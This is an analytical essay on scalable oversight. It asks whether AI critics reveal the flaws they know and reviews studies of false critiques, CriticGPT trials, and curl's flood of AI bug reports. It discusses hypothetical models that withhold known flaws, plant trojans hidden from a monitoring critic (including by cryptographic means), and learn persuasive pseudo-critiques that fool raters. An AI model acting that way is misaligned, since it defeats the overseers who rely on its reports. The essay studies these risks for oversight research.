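*Auditing LMs with counterfactual search* considers a model that knows of a subtle flaw and knows that people would overlook it. Simply asking such a model for critiques might not reveal the flaw. Leike told Filan that a large gap could mean the assistant is "not very aligned because it's not trying very hard to help you". The other explanations could account for the gaps measured so far, but this one would be the most dangerous to overlook.

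The table suggests evidence that would favor each explanation.

| Explanation | Evidence in its favor |
|---|---|
| Cues that are not flaws | The discriminator still does well without the material it needs to judge the answer |
| No short explanation | Experts agree with the verdict but can't explain it either |
| An error nobody can locate | The critic explains the error once someone points to the faulty step |
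| Too little training | Better prompts, more attempts or more examples close the gap, including on new kinds of flaw |
| Withholding | The critic reports flaws that evaluators would find anyway and omits equally simple ones that they would miss |

If more training fails to close the gap, several of these explanations remain possible. A tester can plant flaws and record a one-sentence explanation of each, which rules out the possibility that the flaw has no short explanation. The critic may still have trouble locating the flaw, so the tester should also try showing it where to look.

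### Leike's case that a small gap is reassuring

Leike's argument, as he gave it to Filan, concerns a model that deliberately plants a trojan in its code:

1. The model knows about the trojan, because it put it there.
2. A critic built on the same or a similar model would presumably know about it too.
3. A small gap shows that the critic reports the problems it knows about.
4. So the critic would report the trojan.

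The third step assumes that a trained discriminator will detect every flaw the model can recognise. McAleese and colleagues' results count against this, since their critics named bugs that the discriminator missed. A discriminator trained on ordinary bugs may also miss a trojan. If the discriminator and the critic both miss a flaw the model could have recognised, the gap will be small and falsely reassuring.

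The second step assumes that critic and generator share knowledge, which is partly why Saunders and colleagues trained one model for both jobs. But a copy of the generator has the same weights without having the generator's plan. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault that guards a diamond. In the example, someone who wants to tamper with the vault's camera could think of 100 software vulnerabilities. The attacker considers numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. An equally intelligent observer considers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that any of them was used, and concludes that nothing happened.

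A critic that checked three of the 100 at random would find the right one 3% of the time, and twenty independent attempts would raise this to about 46%. A copy of the generator might do better than chance because it produces the same ideas, but a generator trying to avoid detection could pick an unusual one. Cryptography makes the asymmetry extreme. A generator can multiply two large primes and hide a trojan behind the product, and a copy that sees only the product has no practical way to recover the primes.

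### Labels that record what seems wrong

The argument also depends on accurate labels. Filan objected to Leike that people are poor at recognising flaws, which is why they wanted critics. Training might produce steadily better critiques, or it might settle on what Filan called "pseudo-critiques", which only sound good to people. In the second case, the discriminator would learn to detect things that seem like problems to people.

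Leike called this a valid concern and one of the key questions about scalable oversight. He proposed deliberately training a deceptive model and measuring how much effort it took to get the model past the evaluators and their AI assistants. This is a good experiment, but it can only test kinds of deception researchers know how to produce. He also suggested relying on AI-planted flaws whose stated reasons people can check. Another talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presents the problem as yes-or-no classification without labels.

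Christiano and colleagues give Filan's worry a more exact form. They imagine training a model to answer questions about the vault, and distinguish two things it might learn. A direct translator reports what the model has inferred about the diamond, while a human simulator predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. Both score perfectly on questions that people label correctly. But if people mislabel 5% of the training examples, training favors the simulator, which can score 100% by reproducing their mistakes, while a direct translator that answers every question correctly scores 95%.

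If a discriminator and a critic had both learned to simulate people, they would agree closely. The gap between them could be zero, and neither would report anything that people couldn't already see.

### Flaws that both abilities miss

Even with perfect labels, a zero gap doesn't show how many flaws remain, because the discriminator and the critic can both miss the same ones. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) finds that omitted steps are the hardest type of reasoning error to detect, both for people and for all the models it tests. Prompting a model to look for omissions helped, but also led to more false alarms. Using a second model as the critic may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more of the same mistakes when they come from the same developer or are individually more accurate.

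Models may find their own mistakes especially hard to detect. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests critics on reasoning about sound recordings, only two models judged their own reasoning better than that of others, and some of the best critics were noticeably worse at judging their own. This comparison can mislead if some models make subtler mistakes than others. *Verification Mirage* (2026) uses a more careful design for medical images. Every model judges every model's wrong answers with the source hidden, and the analysis adjusts for how lenient each judge is and how convincing each generator's errors are.

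Running the same critic repeatedly doesn't remove a blind spot. Suppose a critic misses 20% of flaws on each run. If the misses were independent, five runs would leave about 3 flaws in 10,000 unreported. But if it always misses 10% of flaws and sometimes misses the rest, five runs still leave at least 10% unreported. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) recommends testing a verifier on its generator's own errors, because a verifier that does very well on random errors may still accept the errors its generator tends to make.

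Blind spots can also grow without any change to the critic. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) kept the verifier fixed and varied the size of the model under review from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The stronger models made subtler errors, and the verifier missed more of them.

### Choosing between a critic and a better discriminator

A critic may be worth having even when a discriminator is more accurate. Saunders and colleagues' best argument for this involves a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered. People can't label code as having it, so a discriminator trained on their labels won't learn to flag it. A critic trained to write objections that people can verify might still describe it, and a person could then confirm it.

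They also argue that developers have little insight into how a system trained only on outcomes will behave in new situations. When true outcomes are slow or expensive to observe, developers will be tempted to train on a substitute for them. A critique at least gives the evaluator something to check each time.

However, an evaluator who insists on explanations will discard some accurate warnings. Suppose a discriminator flags 100 answers, 90 of which are flawed, and the critic correctly explains the flaw in 60. An evaluator who rejects only answers with a confirmed flaw will accept the 10 sound answers but also 30 flawed ones. That may be acceptable for summaries but dangerous for code that controls a power plant. Where mistakes could do serious harm, it seems better to treat a high discriminator score without a confirmed objection as an unresolved warning and investigate it.

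### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano and colleagues use "eliciting latent knowledge" to mean the general problem of getting a model to report what it knows, including things people can't observe. In one respect this requires less than a critique, because the model doesn't have to explain the flaw. In their example of a vault that protects a diamond, if the model honestly answered "no" when asked whether the diamond was still there, the owner could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked. A solution would therefore be more like a trustworthy discriminator than a critic. People don't need to trust a critic if they can check its reasons, but that works only for flaws they can come to understand.

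AI assistance can help people understand more, but Christiano and colleagues argue that it may not help enough. For some kinds of knowledge, training a network to make good predictions could take fewer resources than any process that also explains the knowledge to people. In their example, a system that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does might take many more resources to train than one that predicts how proteins fold. An AI guarding a vault could then exploit a physical effect that its owners, even with AI assistants, had not yet learned about. They want a method that works in the worst case, so their argument only needs this to be possible, and they don't show that it is likely.

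The simple repair in Villuri and colleagues' study doesn't work for flaws beyond human understanding. They set the new cut-off using either correct labels or the known share of valid conclusions, and an evaluator would have neither for such flaws.

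## How false critiques arise and how common they are

An evaluator who needs a critic usually can't judge the answer without help, so the critique is hard to judge too. Saunders and colleagues point out that an evaluator without independent knowledge can't tell a misleading critique of a good answer from a valid critique of a poor one.

An objection that the evaluator can't check is still some evidence, but only if the critic objects more often to flawed answers than to sound ones. Suppose a share p of all answers is flawed, and the critic objects convincingly to a share h of the flawed answers and a share f of the sound ones. After an objection, the probability that the answer is flawed is

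ph ÷ (ph + (1 − p)f)

If a critic objects to correct work as often as to flawed work, its objection doesn't change the probability that the work is flawed. Some real critics come close to this. In one test in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, GPT-4o rejected almost every buggy program, but also 87.9% of the correct ones. If half the programs are buggy, a rejection raises the probability of a bug from 50% to only 53%.

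### Being asked to find something wrong

Saunders and colleagues required their critic to object to every answer, even those in which labelers found nothing to criticise. This rule causes more problems as generators improve, because such answers become more common. They made up fewer than 15% of answers from the weakest model in the 2022 study, but over 30% of answers from the best ones.

Models that are free to approve an answer can still be very sensitive to the wording of the request. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, from March 2026, gave five models a correct and a buggy program for each of over 700 tasks. The models could not run the programs. One prompt asked only whether the program met its requirement. Another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the verdict was no. The table gives results for MBPP, a collection of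 short Python exercises and the largest of the three task sets.

| Model | Correct programs rejected, verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | Buggy programs accepted, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% | 3.6% |
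| Mistral Small 3.1 | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% | 5.3% |

All five models rejected more correct programs when the prompt also asked for a fix. Asking only for an explanation doubled GPT-4o's false rejections but reduced Mistral's by 13 points. Both longer prompts asked for the verdict first, so writing the explanation probably didn't cause the extra rejections. Apparently the request alone suggests that there is something to fix. GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict in 61 cases, and in 93% of those it had rejected a program that the explanation described as fine.

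GPT-4o accepted 19 buggy MBPP programs when asked only for a verdict and almost none with the longest prompt. But with the longest prompt, it also rejected 267 more correct programs.

These rates are probably too high for current models. Some requirements allow more than one reasonable reading, so a model may reject a reference program because the program follows a different reading. The later models that Farrag tested had far lower rates, though asking for more still raised their rates.

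### Requirements nobody stated

The study also sorted the reasons for 4,190 false rejections. Nearly half (48.2%) were based on a supposed error in the program's logic, often without an example of an input on which it would fail. Another 14.1% were based on a requirement that wasn't in the task, 13.2% on a supposed mistake at a boundary, such as "less than" where the program needed "less than or equal to", and 11.7% on a misreading of the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so most of these false critiques were serious.

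The false claim that `n_lists` mishandles n = 0 would count as an alleged boundary mistake. The study suggests that models treat the tendency of programs to fail at boundaries as proof that the program they are reviewing does.

A critique that adds a requirement is harder to dismiss than a boundary claim, which the evaluator can test. Suppose a critic objects that `n_lists` doesn't raise an error when n is negative. Running the function will confirm this, but nobody asked for an error, so the evaluator has to reread the request and decide whether it implies one.

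The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, met this problem in May 2026. Someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos model had used it to scan curl's code, and the resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, wrote on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that after several hours his team concluded that one was a real vulnerability and another was an ordinary bug. The other three were false positives that described shortcomings already mentioned in curl's documentation. Someone had to know curl's documented behaviour as well as its code to recognise them.

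### Objections the critic cannot check

A critic may also object because it can't tell whether the work is right. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, September 2026) compared three reviewers of different ability on the same set of solutions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had attempted 100 olympiad problems and got 52 right. Each reviewer accepted or rejected every solution without knowing the correct answer, and Gemini revised the rejected ones once.

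| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Right answers after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (the generator itself) | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 52 |

The generator caught the most errors when it reviewed its own work, but it also rejected over a third of its correct answers. One was the answer to a geometry problem about circles through sets of three points. The solution correctly counted 17 such sets and so 17 circles. The reviewer objected that some of the circles might be the same, citing the nine-point circle, a real theorem that puts nine special points of a triangle on one circle. The generator then changed its answer from 17 to 7. In a problem about placing bishops on a chessboard, the same reviewer stated, without justification, a general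 formula that gives 42. The correct answer is 38.

The generator changed its answer after only 3 of the 18 false rejections, each time from right to wrong. If all 18 answers had become wrong, the 9 that self-review repaired would not have made up for them, and only 43 answers would have been right at the end. Tanveer therefore warns that a reviewer can look harmless just because the generator ignores it. A person who can't do the mathematics may find it harder to ignore an objection that cites a real theorem.

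This was a small test with a single generator. The difference between 58 and 64 right answers could easily be due to chance, but the difference in false rejections is much too large for that. Reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution. They knew earlier steps were missing, but the cut may still have led them to make some objections about gaps that weren't there.

A similar problem occurs in patent examination, where the documents are longer. An examiner compares an application with prior art, meaning earlier patents and publications, and writes a decision with reasons. In *PatRe*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had ten models write such decisions for 480 US patents at various stages of examination. When the application should have been granted, the models often invented conflicts with prior art. The table compares the models' grounds for rejection with those of the real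 examiners. A fabrication is a ground that only the model cited, and an omission is a ground that only the examiner cited.

| Ground for rejection | Fabrication rate | Omission rate |
|---|---|---|
| Not the kind of thing that can be patented | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| Not new | 47.5% | 40.3% |
| Obvious, given earlier inventions | 47.6% | 7.6% |
| Unclear or insufficiently described | 60.0% | 19.9% |

With the right documents, all ten models cited the right legal grounds more often, but only five reached the right decision more often, and the other five did so less often. GPT-5-mini reached the right decision 51.4% of the time without documents and 50.0% of the time with the references that the examiner had considered. A model acting as judge gave the decisions GPT-5-mini wrote with those references 7.8 out of 10 for legal style and 3.1 for soundness.

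The models in this study were mostly small or at least a year old, and the real examiners may have been wrong in some cases. Some wrong decisions also didn't involve invented conflicts. For example, the least accurate model often called a rejection final when the applicant could still respond. But the combination of good style and poor substance makes a false critique dangerous to someone who can't check it.

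Adding more critics may not filter out false critiques. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a month-long search for defects in widely used software, in which AI agents proposed vulnerabilities and other agents tried to refute them. All ten reviewers agreed that OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, had a flaw that would let an attacker decrypt messages by watching how the software responded to malformed ones. Another agent then compiled and tested the software and found that the flaw did not exist.

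Over the whole search, review eliminated about 79% of roughly 171 candidates. That figure only approximates the rate of false critiques, because reviewers could also dismiss real vulnerabilities. They unanimously dismissed one candidate that Agarwal later revived and that proved to be real.

### Rewards for sounding right

Training on human ratings can make all of this worse. Suppose a critic earns 1 point when a rater accepts its objection, loses 1 when the rater recognises the objection as false, and earns 0 for reporting that it found no flaw. If raters accept a share u of its false objections, then inventing an objection earns on average

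u − (1 − u) = 2u − 1

If a critic earns nothing for reporting no flaw, and the penalty for a rejected objection equals the reward for an accepted one, a critic that can fool raters more than half the time will earn more on average by inventing a flaw than by admitting that it found none. With no penalty for false objections, fooling raters occasionally is enough. Larger penalties help, but they depend on raters recognising false objections, and people need critics most on work where raters can't do this.

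Filan's worry about pseudo-critiques concerns repeated rounds of this process, in which people use the first critic to help them judge the next one's work. If the first critic's objections merely sound good, then, as Filan put it to Leike, the person and critic together become better at looking for critiques that sound good. The next critic learns from those judgments, and no step in the process supplies the missing knowledge.

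Filan suggested having non-experts use an AI assistant on legal questions, for example, and then having lawyers check whether it had fooled the non-experts. Leike thought such experiments were interesting but limited, because experts make mistakes too, and they disagree with each other on questions like how to align AI. The non-experts also need to know something about the subject. In a preliminary experiment at OpenAI, people who couldn't program tried to find problems in code with an assistant's help, but according to Leike they didn't know what to ask.

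Filan also raised the more hopeful possibility that an AI might be able to convince people that bad work is good, but not that good work is bad. The OpenSSL case is evidence against this, at least when the judges are other AI models. Filan's idea is more plausible for objections that name a specific input or line, because people can test these.

The best evidence that training on human approval can produce persuasive errors is a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which people accepted more wrong answers after RLHF. They did not train critics. To show the same effect for critiques, researchers would have to measure how often people accept a critic's false objections before and after it is trained on their ratings. McAleese and colleagues did train a critic on ratings, but their raters had descriptions of the planted bugs, and reinforcement learning alone made the critic more cautious. It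 is reasonable to predict that RLHF makes false critiques more convincing, but neither experiment shows it.

Rewarding a model only for correctness also has a drawback. When Wen and colleagues did this, their model gave more correct answers, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, its explanations were unconvincing and people often chose "unsure". A critic trained this way might make true objections that people don't believe.

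### When critics approve too much

Other results show the opposite error, in which AI critics approve flawed work. In Tanveer's experiment, gpt-oss-20b missed 21 of 48 wrong answers and falsely rejected only one right answer. A usage limit cut off 16 of its 100 reviews, which were counted as approvals, so it might have caught a few more wrong answers without the limit. Agarwal cites work by Jain and colleagues in which AI judges accepted 96% of good outputs and caught fewer than 25% of bad ones. On average, the models that Kong and colleagues tested accepted invalid proofs at a higher rate than they rejected valid ones.

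You can't predict which error a critic will make from its capability alone. Llama 3.1 8B was tested in both the code-review study and Tanveer's experiment. In the first, it rejected 75% to 92% of correct MBPP programs, depending on the prompt. In the second, it approved 98 of 100 olympiad solutions, including one that gave the answer 6 instead of 133, and it praised that solution's calculations. Presumably a model that can't follow the work gives whatever response its training and the prompt make most likely. Small details can change that response. When Tanveer used a longer prompt, the model returned mostly empty text.

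A more capable critic has some real evidence about whether each answer is correct, and its prompt and training affect how much evidence it takes for it to object. GPT-4o's results on MBPP fit this description, since the longer prompts made it miss fewer bugs but reject more correct programs. Whose work the critic reviews also affects how harsh it is. Gemini was much harsher on its own solutions than gpt-oss-20b was on the same ones, though the difference could also come from the change of critic.

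Which error an evaluator sees more often also depends on how good the generator is. If a share a of answers is right, and the critic falsely rejects a share f of right answers and misses a share m of wrong ones, then false rejections outnumber misses when

a × f > (1 − a) × m

With gpt-oss-20b's error rates, false objections outnumber missed flaws only if the generator is right more than about 96% of the time. With Gemini's error rates on its own work, the threshold is about 30%. If a critic's error rates stay the same while the generator improves, false objections will eventually outnumber missed flaws. In practice, misses may increase too, because better generators make subtler mistakes.

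The less common error can do more harm. One missed flaw in a medical device, for example, could matter more than a hundred false alarms. But false alarms take up the time of the people who have to check them, and curl's history is an unusually detailed example.

### What false bug reports cost curl

In 2019, the curl project began paying outsiders to report security vulnerabilities through the HackerOne platform. By July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities. But according to *Death by a thousand slops* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025), about a fifth of that year's reports were AI-generated junk, and only about 5% of all reports had turned out to be genuine. Some reporters seemed to believe they were helping.

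Each report took three or four members of the seven-person security team at least half an hour each, and sometimes up to three hours. Eight bad reports had arrived in the previous week, requiring 12 to 96 hours of work in total. Some team members had only about three hours a week for curl. With one genuine vulnerability in every 20 reports, the team spent at least 28 hours on the other 19. Not all of those 19 came from AI, but Stenberg noted that bad reports from people had the same effect.

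Lowering a reporter's reputation score on HackerOne did little good, because people could open new accounts. Stenberg considered charging a fee for each report but thought it hostile for an open project. Curl closed its bounty programme on February 1, 2026. Agarwal reports that HackerOne paused another programme, the Internet Bug Bounty, in March 2026 because AI had increased submissions beyond what people could sort through.

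The curl project returned to HackerOne in March 2026, and by April, daniel.haxx.se's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) reported that junk was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025, and nearly all were written with AI. Of these reports, 15% to 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, the same share as before the flood or slightly more. Maintainers of other projects, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. In October he wrote that made-up reports had practically disappeared since the spring.

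It isn't clear how much of this came from better models. Closing the bounty removed the incentive to submit guesses, and models now often supply a working demonstration of the problem, which makes false claims easier to expose.

What remains is mostly exaggeration. In November 2026, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each in a separate report. The team's verdicts appear on daniel.haxx.se:

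| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, but only 5 identified the kind of problem they claimed, partly because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg considered the reports high in quality but far too long. Most described problems that no user had ever run into, and eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when he wrote. The completely wrong report recommended replacing curl's correct code with a version that would have created the vulnerability the report warned about.

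## Testing whether critiques improve human judgement

The curl team could recognise a bad report because it knew the code well. Evaluators who know less will probably judge an answer more harshly after reading a list of objections, even if the objections are false. A trial therefore has to show that critiques made people's verdicts more accurate, which is harder than showing that the verdicts changed. The two best-known trials, both from OpenAI, showed this only in part.

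### The 2022 trial

Saunders and colleagues gave labelers a passage of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words and a summary of one aspect of it, and asked them to list every objection they could think of, with no time limit. The researchers chose longer passages than the critic had trained on because they expected its help to matter more there.

Each summary came from the model, a labeler writing honestly, or a labeler trying to mislead. Labelers reviewed each kind with or without the critic's help, which made six conditions. For a given question, a different person handled each condition. Labelers with help saw eight critiques, minus any duplicates, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful each was. They could copy a critique into their own list with one click and edit it there.

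| Measure | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading summaries: labeler found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Misleading summaries: share of objections that the summary's writer judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Misleading summaries: valid objections per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Model's summaries: labeler objected to something | 54% | 78% |
| Model's summaries: average rating out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

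The first row is the best evidence that the critic helped, because the planted flaws were real. Each percentage has a standard error of 5 points, so the difference is about two and a half standard errors. It is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain. Even with eight critiques to read, labelers missed the planted flaw more than half the time.

The second row is less reassuring than it looks, because labelers' lists of objections were longer with the critic's help but only about as accurate, so they contained more invalid objections. If 71% of objections were valid and there were 0.96 valid ones per summary, labelers with the critic's help made about 1.35 objections per summary, of which 0.39 were invalid. Without help they made about 0.85, of which 0.23 were invalid. Labelers with help therefore made about 70% more invalid objections and 55% more valid ones.

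The lower ratings show that critiques changed people's minds, but nobody knew what rating the summaries deserved. The 4.9 could be more accurate if labelers working alone were too generous, or less accurate if labelers shown critiques gave in to nitpicks. Most of the extra objections were minor, although labelers also reported more major and critical flaws. They edited only 15% of the critiques they used, which could mean the critiques were good or people accepted them without much thought. None of the six conditions used summaries known to be sound, so the trial couldn't measure how often critiques led people to judge good summaries to be bad.

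Saunders and colleagues had first tried a more direct test, in which people compared answers and chose the better one. They planned to treat the combined judgment of five unassisted people as the truth and see whether one person with critiques came closer to it. Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement. The model's critiques produced a small improvement that could easily have been noise. The researchers gave up on the task because it needed too much labelling.

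This result is weak evidence against the critic. Its critiques were much less helpful than human ones at the time, and five unassisted people may all overlook the same flaw, so the test would then penalize anyone who found it. Still, the trial found no clear gain when people chose between answers, which is much closer to what they do in RLHF than listing objections is.

### People, CriticGPT and teams

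In 2024 McAleese and colleagues compared code critiques written by contractors alone, by CriticGPT alone, and by contractors working with CriticGPT. The contractors, who came from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data, reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult manuals, and spent a median of around 50 minutes on each critique. Contractors working with CriticGPT received a form that already contained its critique, and they could keep, edit or delete its comments and add new ones.

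Other contractors, who could see a description of the known bug in each program, then rated the critiques without knowing where they came from. On both inserted and natural bugs, teams wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than people alone, leaving out fewer clear and severe problems. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as those CriticGPT wrote alone. CriticGPT produced far more false critiques and nitpicks than people did, and teams fell in between.

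The contractors often removed comments from the critic's draft but seldom added any, so their main contribution seems to have been filtering. This helped, but teams still made more false or trivial objections than people working alone. Some contractors presumably accepted claims from the critic that they would never have come up with themselves, which is the closest this trial gets to measuring persuasion.

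Pairing CriticGPT with a person didn't make its critiques more popular with raters. On natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to an unaided person's 62.8% of the time and the team's critique to an unaided person's 60.4% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. Raters may have cared more about coverage than about the occasional false objection, or they may not have noticed the false ones.

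Part of the gap between people and the critic may be due to effort. The main reason McAleese and colleagues found for contractors doing worse was that they made fewer comments, followed by unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries and then the difficulty of the bugs. A contractor who finds one serious bug has good reason to reject the program and stop reading, but in this trial their critique would be rated less comprehensive if there was a second one.

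All of these results concern the quality of critiques. McAleese and colleagues assumed that finding more problems would lead to better ratings of the code, and tested this assumption separately on programming competition problems. Contractors saw two solutions, one that passed the problem's tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic helped slightly, but the effect was not statistically significant.

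The researchers suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage, because they had to sample many solutions to find correct ones for such hard problems, while the critic got one attempt at each critique. A stronger critic might well do better. But in both of OpenAI's projects, people with a critic listed more flaws without clearly getting better at picking the right answer.

The most convincing test would train one generator on ratings people made with a critic and another on ratings they made without one, then compare the generators. McAleese and colleagues considered this too expensive. They also warn that a critic could introduce consistent new biases into the ratings, which a generator would then learn.

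A critique can also draw attention away from flaws it doesn't mention. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers review small programs with planted problems. Each developer reviewed one program alone, a second starting from a GPT-4 review, and a third starting from a review that named every planted problem, which the researchers passed off as AI-generated.

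The developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 had raised. With its help they found more minor problems than they did alone, but the number of severe problems they found did not increase, and they concentrated on the lines it had flagged. Even the perfect review saved no time, because they still had to understand each point and check it against the code. Most of the planted problems were issues such as duplicated code or misleading comments, so the result may not apply to serious bugs. The trial also had no condition with deliberately false reviews. Keeping 89% of GPT-4's points could reflect either its accuracy or the developers' trust in it.

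### The audit of "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also ran their critic on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a first annotator had rated "flawless". Most of this data wasn't code, although the critic had trained almost entirely on code. When the critic claimed to have found a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second annotator gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the answers that the first had called flawless.

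The 24% comes only from answers that the critic had flagged, which may have been worse to begin with, so it doesn't show that critiques make people four times as likely to find a flaw. Suppose a second reader without critiques would mark down 60 of 1,000 "flawless" answers, and the critic flags 250 of the 1,000. The more of those 60 that are among the 250, the less the critiques themselves contribute.

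| Of the 60 weak answers, number that the critic flags | Flagged answers marked down without a critique | Marked down with a critique | Effect of reading the critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (no better than chance) | 6% | 24% | 18 points |
| 40 | 16% | 24% | 8 points |
| 60 | 24% | 24% | 0 points |

In the last row, the critic helps choose which answers people should reread, but the text of its critiques adds nothing. The real figure could be anywhere in this range, because McAleese and colleagues don't report the share of answers the critic flagged or how people rate flagged answers without the critique.

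Even after accounting for selection, the measured effect of critiques combines help with persuasion, because some reviewers will have confirmed a real flaw and others will have accepted a false objection to a good answer. To separate the two, a developer could have some reviewers reread flagged answers without the critique, then ask experts to check a sample of the answers that reviewers marked down.

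A developer looking for bad training labels may not care whether the benefit comes from selection or from the text, since both reduce the rereading needed to find them. But if persuasion accounts for much of the 24%, the audit replaces correct labels with wrong ones.

### When the explanation is wrong

Research on fact-checking has measured persuasion more directly. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Half the claims were true. Some participants saw an explanation from ChatGPT, which reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people judged correctly.

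| What people saw | Claims ChatGPT got right | Claims ChatGPT got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| Both the explanation and the passages | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, explanations raised accuracy from 59% to 74%, about the same as the Wikipedia passages did (73%), and people needed one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, people did worse than chance. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they don't seem to have become suspicious. Those who avoided the mistake had most often noticed that the explanation contradicted itself.

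An average improvement like this is poor evidence that evaluators can handle errors. Explanations raised accuracy by 26 points when ChatGPT was right and lowered accuracy by 14 points when ChatGPT was wrong. If people kept trusting ChatGPT as much, explanations would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 35% of the time.

Giving reasons can make a false claim more persuasive. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated trivia statements or news headlines before and after seeing an AI's verdict, which was wrong about half the time. Some saw only the verdict, and others also saw a reason for it. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest explanations or false verdicts without a reason did.

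People who scored well on a test of careful thinking were not reliably protected. Explanations were less convincing when the reason didn't logically support the verdict, but a good critic will rarely make that mistake. The researchers had selected GPT-3's best explanations, so its typical output may have been less persuasive. Even so, the result is a problem for critics, because their main advantage over discriminators is that they give reasons.

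In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) looked for a form of help that doesn't have this drawback. They built an AI fact-checker at Google DeepMind for sentences written by Gemini, and focused on 280 sentences where the fact-checker had low confidence. It judged about 60% of these correctly, while people working alone judged 69% correctly. Separate groups of people then saw different parts of the fact-checker's work.

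Search results with selected quotations raised people's accuracy to 73%. People did better when the AI's verdict was right (79% against 71%) and no worse when it was wrong (64% against 62%). When they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted people when it was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

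In a later round, however, when the same pool of raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and the full output with its confidence score made raters less accurate. A trial with beginners may therefore be a poor guide to how a critic will affect experienced evaluators, and a developer should probably repeat it from time to time.

All three studies used explanations that could support or reject a claim, while a critic argues only against an answer. The studies also used AI systems weaker than current ones. A better critic will make fewer false objections, but people may not be better at spotting those that remain.

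### Trials from 2026

The closest recent test of false criticism comes from *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026). Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, first by themselves and then with an AI's scores and comments. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones. Participants knew that the AI could make mistakes, but not that anyone had planted errors.

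They clearly disagreed with 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. They also disagreed with 10% of the AI's correct scores. This is some evidence against Filan's hope that an AI might be unable to convince people that good work is bad, but it is slight because there were only 9 overly generous scores and 17 overly harsh ones, and some may just have been easier to spot.

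Whether people notice an error is also separate from whether it misleads them. Participants changed their own scores in only 21% of cases after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct score. Committing to a score beforehand may have protected them.

The AI caught some real mistakes. In a video on cell division, the narrator said that DNA replicates during prophase I, when it replicates before division begins. All 12 participants had accepted this as essentially correct, but the AI flagged it. On scores the researchers had not altered, participants' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points on a five-point scale after they saw the AI's comments.

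But no group rescored the videos without the AI, so some of this improvement could come from simply scoring them a second time. The person who set the reference scores had also read the AI's comments. The improvement was 0.05 to 0.10 points when measured against references based only on the participants' original scores.

Participants also agreed with each other more after seeing the AI's scores, which Dong and colleagues take as further evidence that it helped. This seems too generous, because people who read the same comments may agree more even if the comments are wrong. In a tiny study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper using the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The ratings made with the critique are more consistent, but nothing in the study shows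 which set is more accurate.

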